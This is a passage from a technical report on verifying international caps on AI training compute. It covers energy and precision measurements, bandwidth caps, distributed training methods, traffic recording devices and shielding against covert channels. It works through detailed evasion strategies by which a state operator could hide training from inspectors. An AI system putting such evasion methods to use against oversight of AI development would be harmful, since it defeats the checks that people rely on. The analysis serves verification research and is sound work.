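An agreement might limit how much training a state does, for example by capping each run at 10²⁶ operations. The inspector then has to estimate how much computing was done. The obvious measure is energy, because every operation uses some. Total energy is also hard to disguise. Capacitors can smooth out the power fluctuations that training causes, but over a day the building still draws all the energy its chips use.

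Converting energy into a number of operations is harder. If each operation uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), one joule is enough for a trillion operations. But the energy per operation can vary about 25-fold on a single chip, mainly because of the number format. An inspector who wants to count operations therefore needs to know the format, even if it is little help in telling whether the chips are training.

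### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent that sets the number's size, and the rest hold its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more digit bits give finer steps. Integer formats such as int8 have no exponent, so their values are evenly spaced.

The speeds in this table are NVIDIA's published maximums for the A100, a data-center chip from 2020.

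| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | A100 speed (trillion operations per second) | Main uses in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 19.5 | Early training; now mostly the optimiser's copy of the weights |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 312 | Training and inference |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 312 | Training and inference |
| fp8 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | Not supported | Inference and, increasingly, training |
| fp4 | 2 | 1 | Not supported | Inference and, recently, training |
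| int8 | None | 7 | 624 | Mostly inference |

The fp4 format can represent only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make it usable, chips store numbers in small blocks that share a scale factor. If the factor is 0.01, a stored 6 stands for 0.06. NVIDIA calls its version NVFP4.

### Training in eight and four bits

Coarse number formats lose the small weight changes that training makes, so a site that used only coarse formats once looked like an inference site. But in 2024 Scher and Thiergart pointed out that Inflection AI had trained a large model in the coarse fp8 format the year before, and they did not expect precision to distinguish training from inference reliably, even when the operator disguised nothing.

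Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that the number formats fp16 and bf16 each took about three years to reach half of new models. If fp8 follows that pattern, it would become the standard for training around 2028, and 4-bit training might follow if developers can make it stable. However, Epoch AI could identify the training format of only 272 out of 837 notable models, and many recent high-profile developers disclose little.

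Large-scale 4-bit training arrived sooner than that. In December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported stable training in NVFP4 on up to 25 trillion tokens. Six months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion active for each token, that NVIDIA trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To measure how the coarse format affected prediction error, the company switched to bf16 at three points in the run and continued training for 74 billion tokens. The error differed between the two formats by less than 0.4 per cent on average.

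By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, that run took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, one-fifteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. NVIDIA also released the finished model in NVFP4 for inference, so one model has now used the format for both training and inference.

An inspector in China would face a similar overlap. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training system built around fp8, with a later stage that adapts the model to fp4. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts with the same fp4 weights it uses for ordinary inference.

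High precision doesn't prove training either. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 commercial services that run the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Thirteen ran it in bf16, and six used fp8 or a similar faster version.

Int8 is still a somewhat better sign of inference, but researchers have begun to train with it. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights in an 8-bit integer format and found almost no loss of quality. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used int8 for most of the arithmetic in both the forward and backward passes of a model with 1.6 billion weights. The run took about 28 days on 48 H100 chips, and the researchers had to fix two kinds of instability. The model scored below a similar one trained in the ordinary way, but that model was trained on ten times as much data, so the comparison doesn't show how int8 affected quality.

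The larger of these int8 runs, OPEN-1B, took roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, about 25,000 times fewer than the threshold. The runs show that inspectors can't safely rule out training on the basis of int8 use, but they don't show that a state could train a frontier model that way.

### The high-precision remainder

Low-precision training still uses some high precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained an 8-billion-weight model with every layer in NVFP4, and the training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15 per cent of the layers in bf16 prevented this. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-bit run that kept the weights in bf16 and the optimiser's copy of the weights, its running averages and the gradient sums in fp32. OPEN-1B's optimiser also worked in fp32.

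A very small burst of fp32 arithmetic once per iteration could therefore reveal training. In the Dory run, each update followed about 6.3 million tokens. At six operations per token, each weight was used in about 38 million operations per iteration, of which perhaps a dozen or two were for the update. An average over a minute would not show them. The inspector would have to detect the update as it happens, which a probe on the supply cable can already do from the dip in current. Inference also uses fp32 for some small steps, so the presence of fp32 alone would not prove that the operator is training a model.

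### Who controls a reading of the format

The chip's detailed performance counters can show which arithmetic circuits are busy, which often reveals the number format. But those readings pass through the operator's driver, which can replace them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that hardware-backed reports would give more confidence that a reading came from the right chip. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't yet sign such readings.

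A model's answers also give evidence of the numerical format it runs in. On a scale where 100 means identical output patterns, *Token Arena* found that the bf16 services averaged 99.7 against a bf16 reference and the faster versions averaged 92.1. An inspector with a trustworthy reference copy of the model could use this method if the operator let the inspector send questions to the model. The operator would still choose which chips answered, so the test would reveal the format used for those answers but nothing about the rest of the site.

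Rerunning declared work is a more direct check on precision, because every format rounds differently and a rerun in the wrong format produces different numbers. Reruns in the right format can also differ slightly, because chips may add long lists of numbers in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues removed this variation by fixing the order of every sum when they trained their model, OPEN-1B. Anyone can replay a step of that training run on a different type of chip and get exactly the same bits. A state would have to adopt such software for its own models, which are far larger than OPEN-1B.

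The inspector also cannot work out the number format from power alone, because that would require knowing how many operations the chip performed, which is what the inspector is trying to find out.

Re-running work and querying the model can confirm the numerical format only of work the operator has declared. These methods can't check hidden work, so the operator can run it in whatever format uses the least energy.

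### The energy cost of one operation

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computing this freedom allows. They start from the physics of a chip, where circuits use energy when their bits switch between 0 and 1. The energy per operation is

*r* = *α* · *C* · *V*²

where *C* is the electrical capacitance of the circuits that one operation involves, *α* is the share of it that switches, and *V* is the supply voltage. A wider number format involves more circuitry and so raises *C*. The data affect *α*, since multiplying zeros over and over switches few bits. The clock speed doesn't appear in the formula, because a faster clock raises the power and the number of operations together. However, a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

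The researchers ran matrix multiplications on an A100 in 60 combinations of format, data and memory use. The energy per operation changed by a factor of 13.5 when they changed only the format, 1.88 when they changed only the data values, and 1.04 when they moved the data from on-chip memory to main memory. They couldn't test the effect of voltage because the computing service did not let them set the clock. They assumed the voltage could vary by 10 per cent either way, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

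Energy use ranged from 0.786 picojoules per operation for int8 with zeros to 19.5 for fp32 with data chosen to switch as many bits as possible. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. An operator that could declare fp32 and secretly run int8 would have so much spare energy that the meter would hardly limit its hidden computing. The main calculation therefore assumes that the inspector has checked the declared format. If that format is fp16, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.

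### How much work the meter can miss

Suppose that the operator performs *D* declared operations at an energy cost of *r* each, and *H* hidden operations at a cost of *q* each. The overhead *E*₀ is the energy that the chip would use without doing any of this work. The meter measures the total:

*E* = *r* · *D* + *q* · *H* + *E*₀

The inspector knows *E* and *D*, but not the other values. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to accept any total up to the highest that the declared work could explain, which is *r*(max) · *D* + *E*₀(max). A cheating operator keeps the declared work and the overhead as cheap as possible and spends the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide is

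*H* = [ (*r*(max) − *r*(min)) · *D* + *E*₀(max) − *E*₀(min) ] / *q*

The hidden work also has to fit into the chip's free time. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, and let *γ* be the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. With *N* as the number of operations that the chip could do in the declared format over the whole period, the limit is

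*H* = *γ* · (1 − *h*) · *N*

More declared work gives the operator more spare energy but less spare time. The operator can hide the most computing when the limits set by energy and time are equal.

To find *q*, Kimpson and colleagues recorded ten-second windows with a fixed amount of declared work and increasing amounts of hidden int8 work. Each hidden operation added 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower end of the statistical range, 0.51. This added energy is less than the chip's average energy per operation because the chip draws its idle power whether or not it does hidden work. The overhead ranged from 59.8 watts on a cold chip to 101.0 watts just after a heavy job, a difference of 41.2 watts that includes an allowance for meter error.

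With these values, the two limits meet when the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip:

- The declared work runs at 131 trillion operations per second. Its cost is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules per operation, which frees up to 143 watts.
- The uncertain overhead adds 41 watts, for a total of 184 watts.
- At 0.51 picojoules each, 184 watts pays for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second.
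- The chip has 58 per cent of its time left. Int8 runs at up to 624 trillion operations per second, so about 362 trillion fit.

The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second in fp16, so the hidden work comes to 1.16 times the chip's fp16 capacity, which Kimpson and colleagues describe as 1.16 machines. The figure can exceed one because the chip runs int8 twice as fast as fp16 and each int8 operation counts as a full operation.

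### What an operator could reach in practice

The 1.16 is an upper limit, and probably too high. It assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and that the chip reaches its published speeds. In the researchers' own programs, int8 was only 1.25 times as fast as fp16, which would lower the limit to 0.91.

An experiment tested how much computing could be hidden in practice by comparing pairs of runs with matching energy. The honest run did a set number of fp16 multiplications on data that switched many bits, then idled. The cheating run did the same number of multiplications on data that switched fewer bits and so used less energy, then added hidden int8 work until the energy matched. Every cheating run passed the inspector's test. The most successful hid 0.41 machines' worth of computing while the declared work took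 up 22 per cent of the chip; the formula allows 0.72 at that level. The true maximum for this set-up therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Neither number measures useful hidden work. The 0.51 picojoules come from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing, and the hidden work in the matched runs used almost as little energy, at 0.54 picojoules. When the researchers ran one layer of a real language model in int8 on ordinary text, it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the spare energy in the most successful run would have been enough to run only about 0.09 machines.

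Using the declared work as a disguise has a similar weakness. In a separate test, processing ordinary-looking data took about as much energy per operation as processing data chosen to switch the most bits. An honest operator's energy use per operation would therefore normally be near the top of the range, and a cheating operator would free up energy for hidden work by running the declared work on data that takes unusually little energy to process. That is easy if the declared job exists only as cover, but an operator whose declared job is answering real users' questions has far less control over the data.

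### Adding information and assumptions

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far the limit falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. Each row in the table includes the knowledge and assumptions from the rows above it.

| Added condition | Most hidden work, in machines | Can an inspector rely on it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter and checked fp16 format | 1.16 | Only with a way to check the format |
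| Known clock speed and memory use | Not calculated | No |
| Re-execution of the declared work | 0.34 | No, because it needs the known clock speed |
| Hidden work as costly as a real model layer | 0.071 | It is an assumption about the operator |
| Chip warm throughout | 0.059 | Plausible for a busy chip, but the rows above must hold |

Re-execution helps because the inspector can measure how much energy the declared work uses, with its real data, on trusted hardware. The inspector's chips will not match the operator's exactly. Three more A100s gave values within 2 to 3 per cent of the original, and the limit of 0.34 assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. The difference could be larger between chips from different makers, and at 0.2 picojoules the limit would be about 0.54.

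Not knowing the clock speed is the more serious gap. It lets the operator run the declared work at a lower voltage than the inspector used for the rerun, so the limit stays at about 1 and re-execution adds almost nothing to the format check. The chip could report its own clock through a protected channel, the site could lock all clocks to one setting, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready to use.

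The next fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, occurs because realistic hidden work uses more energy per operation. This effect doesn't depend on re-execution, since using 2.53 picojoules in the original calculation lowers the limit from 1.16 to about 0.40 with only a meter and a format check. But the 2.53 figure comes from two versions of one layer of a finished model. The researchers don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy, and a backward pass could use more or less per operation.

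The last step excludes cold chips, since a chip that is busy throughout can't have the overhead of one that has just started. The remaining uncertainty of 31.3 watts accounts for most of the 0.059 limit, which a trusted direct reading of the overhead would reduce to 0.030.

### Guessing the format of hidden work

The researchers also consider an inspector who assumes that any hidden work runs in fp16. Under that assumption, the operator loses the speed advantage of int8 and uses more energy per operation, so the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because a state would want to train a frontier model, and training in int8 could not realistically produce one.

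That is reasonable for the A100, which supports neither fp8 nor fp4. It is much less reasonable for newer chips, on which NVIDIA has trained a 550-billion-weight model mostly in 4 bits. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA cut int8 speed sharply in its B300 and Rubin chips while raising fp8 speed, because developers preferred small floating-point formats. The fast format for hidden work on these chips would therefore be fp8 or fp4.

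If hidden fp4 work ran four times as fast as declared 16-bit work, and the A100's energy figures still applied, the formula would give a limit of about 1.6 machines. The energy figures would certainly differ, so this result indicates only the direction of the effect. An agreement signed now would cover many of these newer chips, and inspectors would need to repeat the measurements on them.

### From one chip to a large run

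At the limit of 1.16 machines, hiding 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 36,000 A100s. At 0.34 it would take about 120,000, and at 0.059 about 700,000. All of these chips would also have to be doing declared work. The meter alone would not stop a state with a few large sites from exceeding the threshold, but the full set of conditions would make it very difficult. Newer chips are several times faster, so fewer would be needed.

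These figures are rough because Kimpson and colleagues have no whole-site version of the formula. An operator with thousands of chips can choose how to spread the declared work among them, and different chips may run different number formats. The researchers also read the energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a meter on the building's supply would include cooling and losses in the power equipment, which makes the overhead less certain. Every extra 10 watts of uncertainty per chip would add about 0.013 machines to the lowest limit of 0.059.

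The operator's declaration should also count all the operations that the chips execute, including repeated ones. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares 10²⁵ operations, based on the size of the model and its data, while the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector using the declared number would find more energy use than expected and might accuse an honest operator of cheating. If the inspector instead allowed an extra 50 per cent without checking, a cheating operator could hide additional work equal to half the declared amount.

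### Estimating the size of a known training run

The hidden-computing limit describes the worst case. A small experiment on two V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, looked at an easier problem, which was to estimate the size of a run when the inspector already knows that it is training. The estimate used the chips' power, the activity of their memory and the traffic between them:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for memory − energy for traffic − fixed overhead) / energy per operation

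The researcher ran 88 training set-ups with different model shapes and batch sizes, ten times each, then used two-thirds of the set-ups to fit the values in the formula and the rest to test it. The median error was 15.1 per cent. Leaving out the memory and traffic signals reduced it to 12.9 per cent. A small neural network that used all three signals and the length of the run reached 10.4 per cent.

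The researcher then tried to make the estimates too low without using more than twice the usual chip-hours. The strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low. Unusual model shapes and batch sizes caused the largest errors, while limiting the chips' power had little effect. The neural network was the most accurate on ordinary runs but the easiest to mislead. Pauses also made the monitor count one run as four smaller ones, though an inspector could avoid that by adding up all the training at a site.

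A 41 per cent underestimate would make a run of 10²⁶ operations look like one of 5.9 × 10²⁵. To catch such a run, the inspector would have to raise an alarm at 59 per cent of the legal limit and then investigate honest operators whose runs were under it. A state might also find disguises that work better. One person designed both the estimator and the disguises, and the readings came from the chips' own software, so a state could forge them.

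Every run also used fp16, so the experiment did not test numerical precision, the factor that matters most for energy. On the A100, int8 multiplications of zeros added 31 per cent less energy per operation than fp16 ones. An estimator fitted to fp16 could therefore undercount int8 operations by about a third, even without any other disguise.

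## Network traffic and limits on bandwidth

Power and precision readings describe what each chip does, but a large training run also depends on the data the chips send each other. An inspector can watch the volume and timing of that traffic, limit how much data the links can carry, or record the data for later checks.

### What travels over each link

Developers split a large model across several chips, so that each chip holds a slice of every layer. In both training and inference, the chips compute a layer by exchanging intermediate results, called activations, over links inside the server that can carry terabytes per second. Training adds a backward pass, but its exchanges are similar, so heavy traffic between neighbouring chips doesn't show whether they are running training or inference.

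The traffic between groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model is much more revealing. In Scher and Thiergart's example, which uses Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 chips, each group sends about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds during training, or 131 GB a second. During inference, the same group takes in about 85 KB of text a second when it only reads prompts, which is about 1.5 million times less.

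| Link | Training | Inference | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a server | Activations, and their gradients in the backward pass | Activations | Poorly |
| Between groups of chips | Gradients | Tokens, and sometimes stored prompt data | Well, if the group is chosen carefully |
| Out of the building | Little, unless several sites share a run | Prompts and answers | Only for runs spread over several sites |

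Stored prompt data is the main complication. Operators often run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so the prefill group must send its intermediate results for the whole prompt to the decode group. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes this traffic as high-bandwidth. An inspector who measured it between the two groups could mistake it for training. One solution is to draw the boundary around both groups, since a modern rack has enough memory for two copies of even the largest models.

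### Volume and timing as a signature

In ordinary training, gradients cross the links between groups of chips in one large burst per iteration. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists traffic between chips as possible evidence about the computation and the network's layout.

An operator can blur this signature by padding permitted work with meaningless data, spreading each exchange over a longer time, or compressing it. Spreading and compression may cost very little, because developers already use them to save on network equipment. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided a model into 24 pieces and exchanged one piece per iteration while the chips kept computing, which replaced large bursts with a steady, much smaller flow. Their aim was efficiency and reliability, but an inspector looking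 for bursts would still have trouble with this traffic.

None of the 2026 experiments on disguised training measured traffic between servers, so they provide no detection rate for this signature. An inspector would be unwise to rely on traffic readings against a state.

### A physical cap

A cap on bandwidth restrains training even if the inspector can't tell that training is happening. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, chips have fast links within a group of about 128, but only a slow link connects the group to everything else. Inspectors, aided by cameras, check the cables and network equipment, and don't need to see any code, weights or data.

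Suppose that each of the 128 chips generates 2,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, the group produces about 1 MB of text a second, and the inspector caps its link at that rate. The operator then tries to use the group for training a model with 100 billion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, each exchange of gradients is

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB

Sending 200 GB at 1 MB a second takes 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. A run that sends this much in each of 10,000 iterations would take more than 60 years.

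The operator could instead give each group different layers of the model and send activations from one group to the next. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a model designed to be split this way, each token requires 10 KB of activations. A link of 1 MB a second could carry activations for only 100 tokens a second, while the Llama run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

The cap also burdens honest operators. Loading a 200 GB model into the chips would take the same 2.3 days, and the link might be too slow for images or video. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that restores full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. But at a typical 400 gigabits a second, a 200 GB exchange takes four seconds, so each opening would also allow a full exchange between groups in a hidden training run. The inspector would have to check that only declared weights enter during the opening and that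 nothing leaves.

Even under a perfect bandwidth cap, each group of chips can still train a model by itself. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 128 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. That is 250 times below a threshold of 10²⁶, but enough for many experiments on small models. Clymer suggests in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that developers might keep improving their methods this way, because only the results of the experiments would need to cross the capped links.

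Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth caps could be ready in less than two years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that small clusters with verified low outside bandwidth might be exempt from more detailed checks, which would be an incentive to accept the caps.

### Training with fewer and smaller exchanges

The 60-year figure assumes that the groups exchange complete gradients at every iteration. Developers who want to train over ordinary internet connections have greatly reduced this traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many iterations before the groups exchange and combine the overall changes in their weights. If they do this every 30 iterations, they exchange data 30 times less often.

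*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined this approach with strong compression to train a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The sites exchanged weight changes every 30 iterations, spending about 70 seconds on communication for every 20 minutes of computing. The model scored roughly as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center on almost twice as many tokens. The run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold.

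The compression method, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) also tested on smaller models, sends only the largest changes. From each block of 4,096 weights, a site sends 64 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The site keeps the remainder and adds it to the next round. This comes to 0.22 bits per weight, or 73 times less than a 16-bit gradient. (The paper's figure of more than 146 corresponds to 32-bit gradients.)

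With this compression, a site in the 72-billion-weight run would send about 2 GB per exchange. Lidin and colleagues give an upload limit of 110 megabits a second, but at that speed 2 GB would take more than two minutes rather than 70 seconds. The limit may therefore not cover all of a site's traffic, so it is safer to base a cap on the amount of data than on the quoted link speeds.

For the 100-billion-weight model, the compressed exchange would be about 2.7 GB. The table assumes six-second iterations and chips that can keep computing while the data travel. Scher and Thiergart suggested the slower cap, 125 KB (one megabit) a second.

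| Exchange | Data sent each time | Slowdown at 1 MB a second | Slowdown at 125 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every iteration, uncompressed | 200 GB | 33,000 times | 270,000 times |
| Every 30 iterations, uncompressed | 200 GB | 1,100 times | 8,900 times |
| Every 30 iterations, compressed | 2.7 GB | 15 times | 120 times |
| Every 500 iterations, compressed | 2.7 GB | None | 7 times |

The 1 MB cap seemed to slow ordinary training drastically, but methods that already work on a large model reduce the slowdown to a factor of 15. Only the slower cap still meets Scher and Thiergart's target of making a forbidden run take 100 times as long, and it too would fall short if the run went 500 iterations between exchanges.

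A developer probably couldn't train a model of this size with such rare exchanges. In the research that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, exchanging every 500 iterations worked for a model with 150 million weights, but a model with 1.1 billion did slightly worse than normal at 125 iterations and worse still at 500. The table's other assumptions also favor the operator. It counts only the time to send data, although each group must also receive the combined changes, and it assumes that the delay doesn't harm learning. If the chips had to wait for each exchange, the run in the last row would take almost twice as long even at 1 MB a second.

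The inspector can't keep lowering the cap, because inference needs some bandwidth. Clymer uses Google's reported traffic to estimate that a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s takes in roughly 20 KB of text a second on average. A cap of 100 KB a second per rack would leave a little room for busy periods. Scher and Thiergart already suggest a cap close to that.

Other developers are working on the delays caused by synchronizing distant chips. Douillard and colleagues let each group of chips train at its own pace and send its changes to a central computer, which doesn't wait for slow or broken groups. This used about a hundred times less bandwidth than standard training, and models with up to 9 billion weights performed about as well. Google DeepMind (2026) reports using the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.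 Those links are at least 250 times faster than the 1 MB cap, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work under it. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also drops the requirement that all groups have the same weights after an exchange, with results close to DiLoCo's.

Such methods keep improving, so an agreement that relied on caps would need regular reviews of both the limit and the size of the groups.

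### The objection from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could get around a bandwidth cap without better compression, because most of its computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks. These attempts are ordinary inference and produce ordinary text.

Clymer imagines an operator with 95 per cent of its chips at sites with capped bandwidth and 5 per cent at a hidden site. The capped sites generate attempts and send the most useful ones to the hidden site, which does the training. Only text has to leave the capped sites, so the cap hardly interferes. If the country had a million chips, the hidden site would have 50,000. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find a site of about that size, unless the operator split it up.

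However, the hidden site must repeatedly send back new weights so that the model making the attempts keeps up with the training. At 100 KB a second, a full 100 GB model would take more than 11 days to upload. Clymer suggests the operator could divide the model into independent parts of about 3 GB, each running on its own rack, which would cut the upload to about eight hours. Developers normally update the model every few minutes, but Clymer expects reinforcement learning could tolerate a delay of several hours. The hidden site might also send only compressed changes to the weights, as in distributed training.

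An inspector could make these uploads much harder by regularly wiping the chips' memory. The chips would fill their memory with random data that the inspector can check, then reload the declared model through a faster link. If this happened every few minutes, an eight-hour upload could never finish. But the wipe would have to cover more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory, and Clymer thinks this may be impractical because the operator's hardware could contain memory the inspector doesn't know about.

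The operator also has to send the undeclared model's attempts out over the network. If the inspector records the traffic and re-executes a sample of the declared work, text from an undeclared model will usually fail the check. Clymer reports that current prototypes tolerate mismatches in about 1 per cent of outputs, so an operator might hide its best attempts among them. Clymer thinks that training on the best 1 per cent would probably still work, but also cites an experiment in which performance began to fall when developers kept only one attempt in 16. Hiding attempts this way may therefore work less well than Clymer's essay suggests, even before inspectors reduce the tolerance to the essay's target of 0.01 per cent.

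A third option is to show that declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computing or memory at the capped sites, so that the operator would gain little from using those sites for hidden attempts. The lowest energy-based limit on hidden computing, 0.059 machines per chip, comes close to this threshold, but it depends on conditions that inspectors can't yet meet.

Clymer originally called it an open question whether governments could introduce such checks quickly, then added a note saying that they probably could and that prototypes of some were likely within months. The objection is strong against a bandwidth cap alone but weaker against a cap combined with re-execution. It also matters less for an agreement aimed at the long initial training of new models, because reinforcement learning starts from an existing model.

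### Recording the traffic at the building's edge

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device for recording everything that enters or leaves a data center. The device computes a hash of each stretch of data and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stores the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. The operator can't substitute other data, because its hash wouldn't match. The facility re-runs the declared work and checks that it produces the recorded output, without showing the data to the inspector.

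The device also removes places to hide messages. It replaces freely chosen fields in packet headers with random numbers that both sides generate together, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive splitters in the optical fibres give each side its own copy of the signals for checking the other's equipment.

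Storage would be affordable. A site with 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data center. Most of this volume is formatting, because a commercial service may add about 200 bytes of it to every token. Under a 1 MB cap, the operator would have to add the formatting outside the capped group.

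The device hasn't been built yet. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data center. They point out that similar hardware already works at full speed in other fields, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

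The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Re-execution doesn't always reproduce an answer exactly, and an operator can hide data in the differences that the inspector tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could leak 0.1 bits per token this way. For 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. A compressed 2.7 GB update would take about nine minutes. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has released such software for its V4 model.

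The design doesn't limit data hidden in incoming traffic, such as prompts, so it wouldn't by itself stop an operator from sending new weights to a capped site. It also doesn't reveal what happens inside the building. An operator could still train models there, and the device would only make it harder to get the results out.

### Taps inside the data center

An inspector needs taps closer to the chips to see the computation itself. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the links between individual chips, because these links are proprietary and carry about a terabyte a second, and the chip's memory sits in the same package. Links between servers carry about 100 GB a second and are easier to modify, but an inspector would learn less from them. Either kind of tap could fill a 1-terabyte drive within seconds, so the inspector would have to record random samples or process the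 data immediately.

In Baker and colleagues' outline, the taps record samples of the data together with the kernels, the small programs that tell a chip which calculations to do. The inspector re-runs some kernels on secure chips to confirm that they do what the operator says. The inspector must then establish from the kernels, the recorded data and the operator's declarations that the cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call "an unsolved problem".

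They suggest two ways to compare the declared code with the recorded kernels. The inspector could start from the code and work out which kernels and data it should produce, perhaps with a compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) that both sides trust. Or the inspector could start from the kernels and try to reconstruct the code. Encryption would obstruct both methods, so the operator might have to give the keys to chips that the operator itself oversees.

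### Channels outside the monitored cables

Bandwidth caps and network taps work only if the data can't take another route. MIRI's study, based on a three-week literature review, covers the possibility that a government hides transmitters inside its own servers. Researchers elsewhere have sent 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete using only the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips, and 17 million bits a second through 6 centimetres of steel using ultrasound. Power cables and cooling water can also carry data.

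MIRI proposes limiting hidden communication to a few kilobits a second, which is too little for most purposes, rather than trying to block it entirely. At 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would take more than three years to transfer. A compressed update of 2.7 GB would take about 50 days.

The approach relies on a formula from information theory for the most data a noisy channel can carry:

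*C* = *B* · log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the number of bits per second, *B* the width of the frequency band, and *S*/*N* the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit a second, the inspector has to make the noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the hidden signal. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. Because the inspector knows the jamming pattern, the inspector's sensors can subtract it and listen for transmitters.

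MIRI's example protects a block of eight racks:

- Sheet metal surrounds the block and separates the racks, and jammers and radio sensors operate inside.
- Filters and jamming suppress signals in the power cables.
- Cooling water falls through open air in a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and exposes hidden cables.
- Vibration isolation separates the racks from the floor.
- A glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up from below.

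The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per block, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. MIRI is least sure about the price of the power filters. Guards and inspections would add to the total. Each inspection that took apart ten racks would destroy or disable tens of millions of dollars of equipment. If the operator had tampered with a tenth of the racks, and taking apart a tampered rack always revealed it, inspecting ten racks at random would catch the operator with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

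This design has no prototype either, and MIRI expects states would want to build one and have experts attack it before relying on it. MIRI is also unsure whether even a complete teardown would expose the best-hidden hardware.

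## Comparing readings with recordings of permitted work

Even with a trustworthy sensor, an inspector needs something to compare its readings with. The classifiers in the earlier experiments relied on labelled examples of training. As a fix, Scher and Thiergart proposed comparing readings with recordings of the operator's permitted work instead. Kimpson calls this a signature check. In November 2026 he published a test of a signature check that used a sensor outside the chip. He had found no earlier study of that kind.

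### What the inspector records

Scher and Thiergart define a signature narrowly, for example as inference with the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, in 8 bits, on 128 H100s. They expect a few popular models to account for much of a country's inference, so a short list of signatures could cover many of its chips.

The inspector doesn't need to see real users' data while reviewing the code. A model should produce about the same power and traffic readings whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. The operator can therefore use harmless prompts for the recording and keep the sensitive ones private.

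The inspector has to come back more often if small changes to a workload change its signature. Scher and Thiergart don't know, for instance, whether a model running on 16 chips would match a recording of the same model running on 128.

### A narrower target for a disguise

To get past a signature check, an operator has to make its training look like the declared work, whereas making it look unlike the examples of training is enough to get past a training detector.

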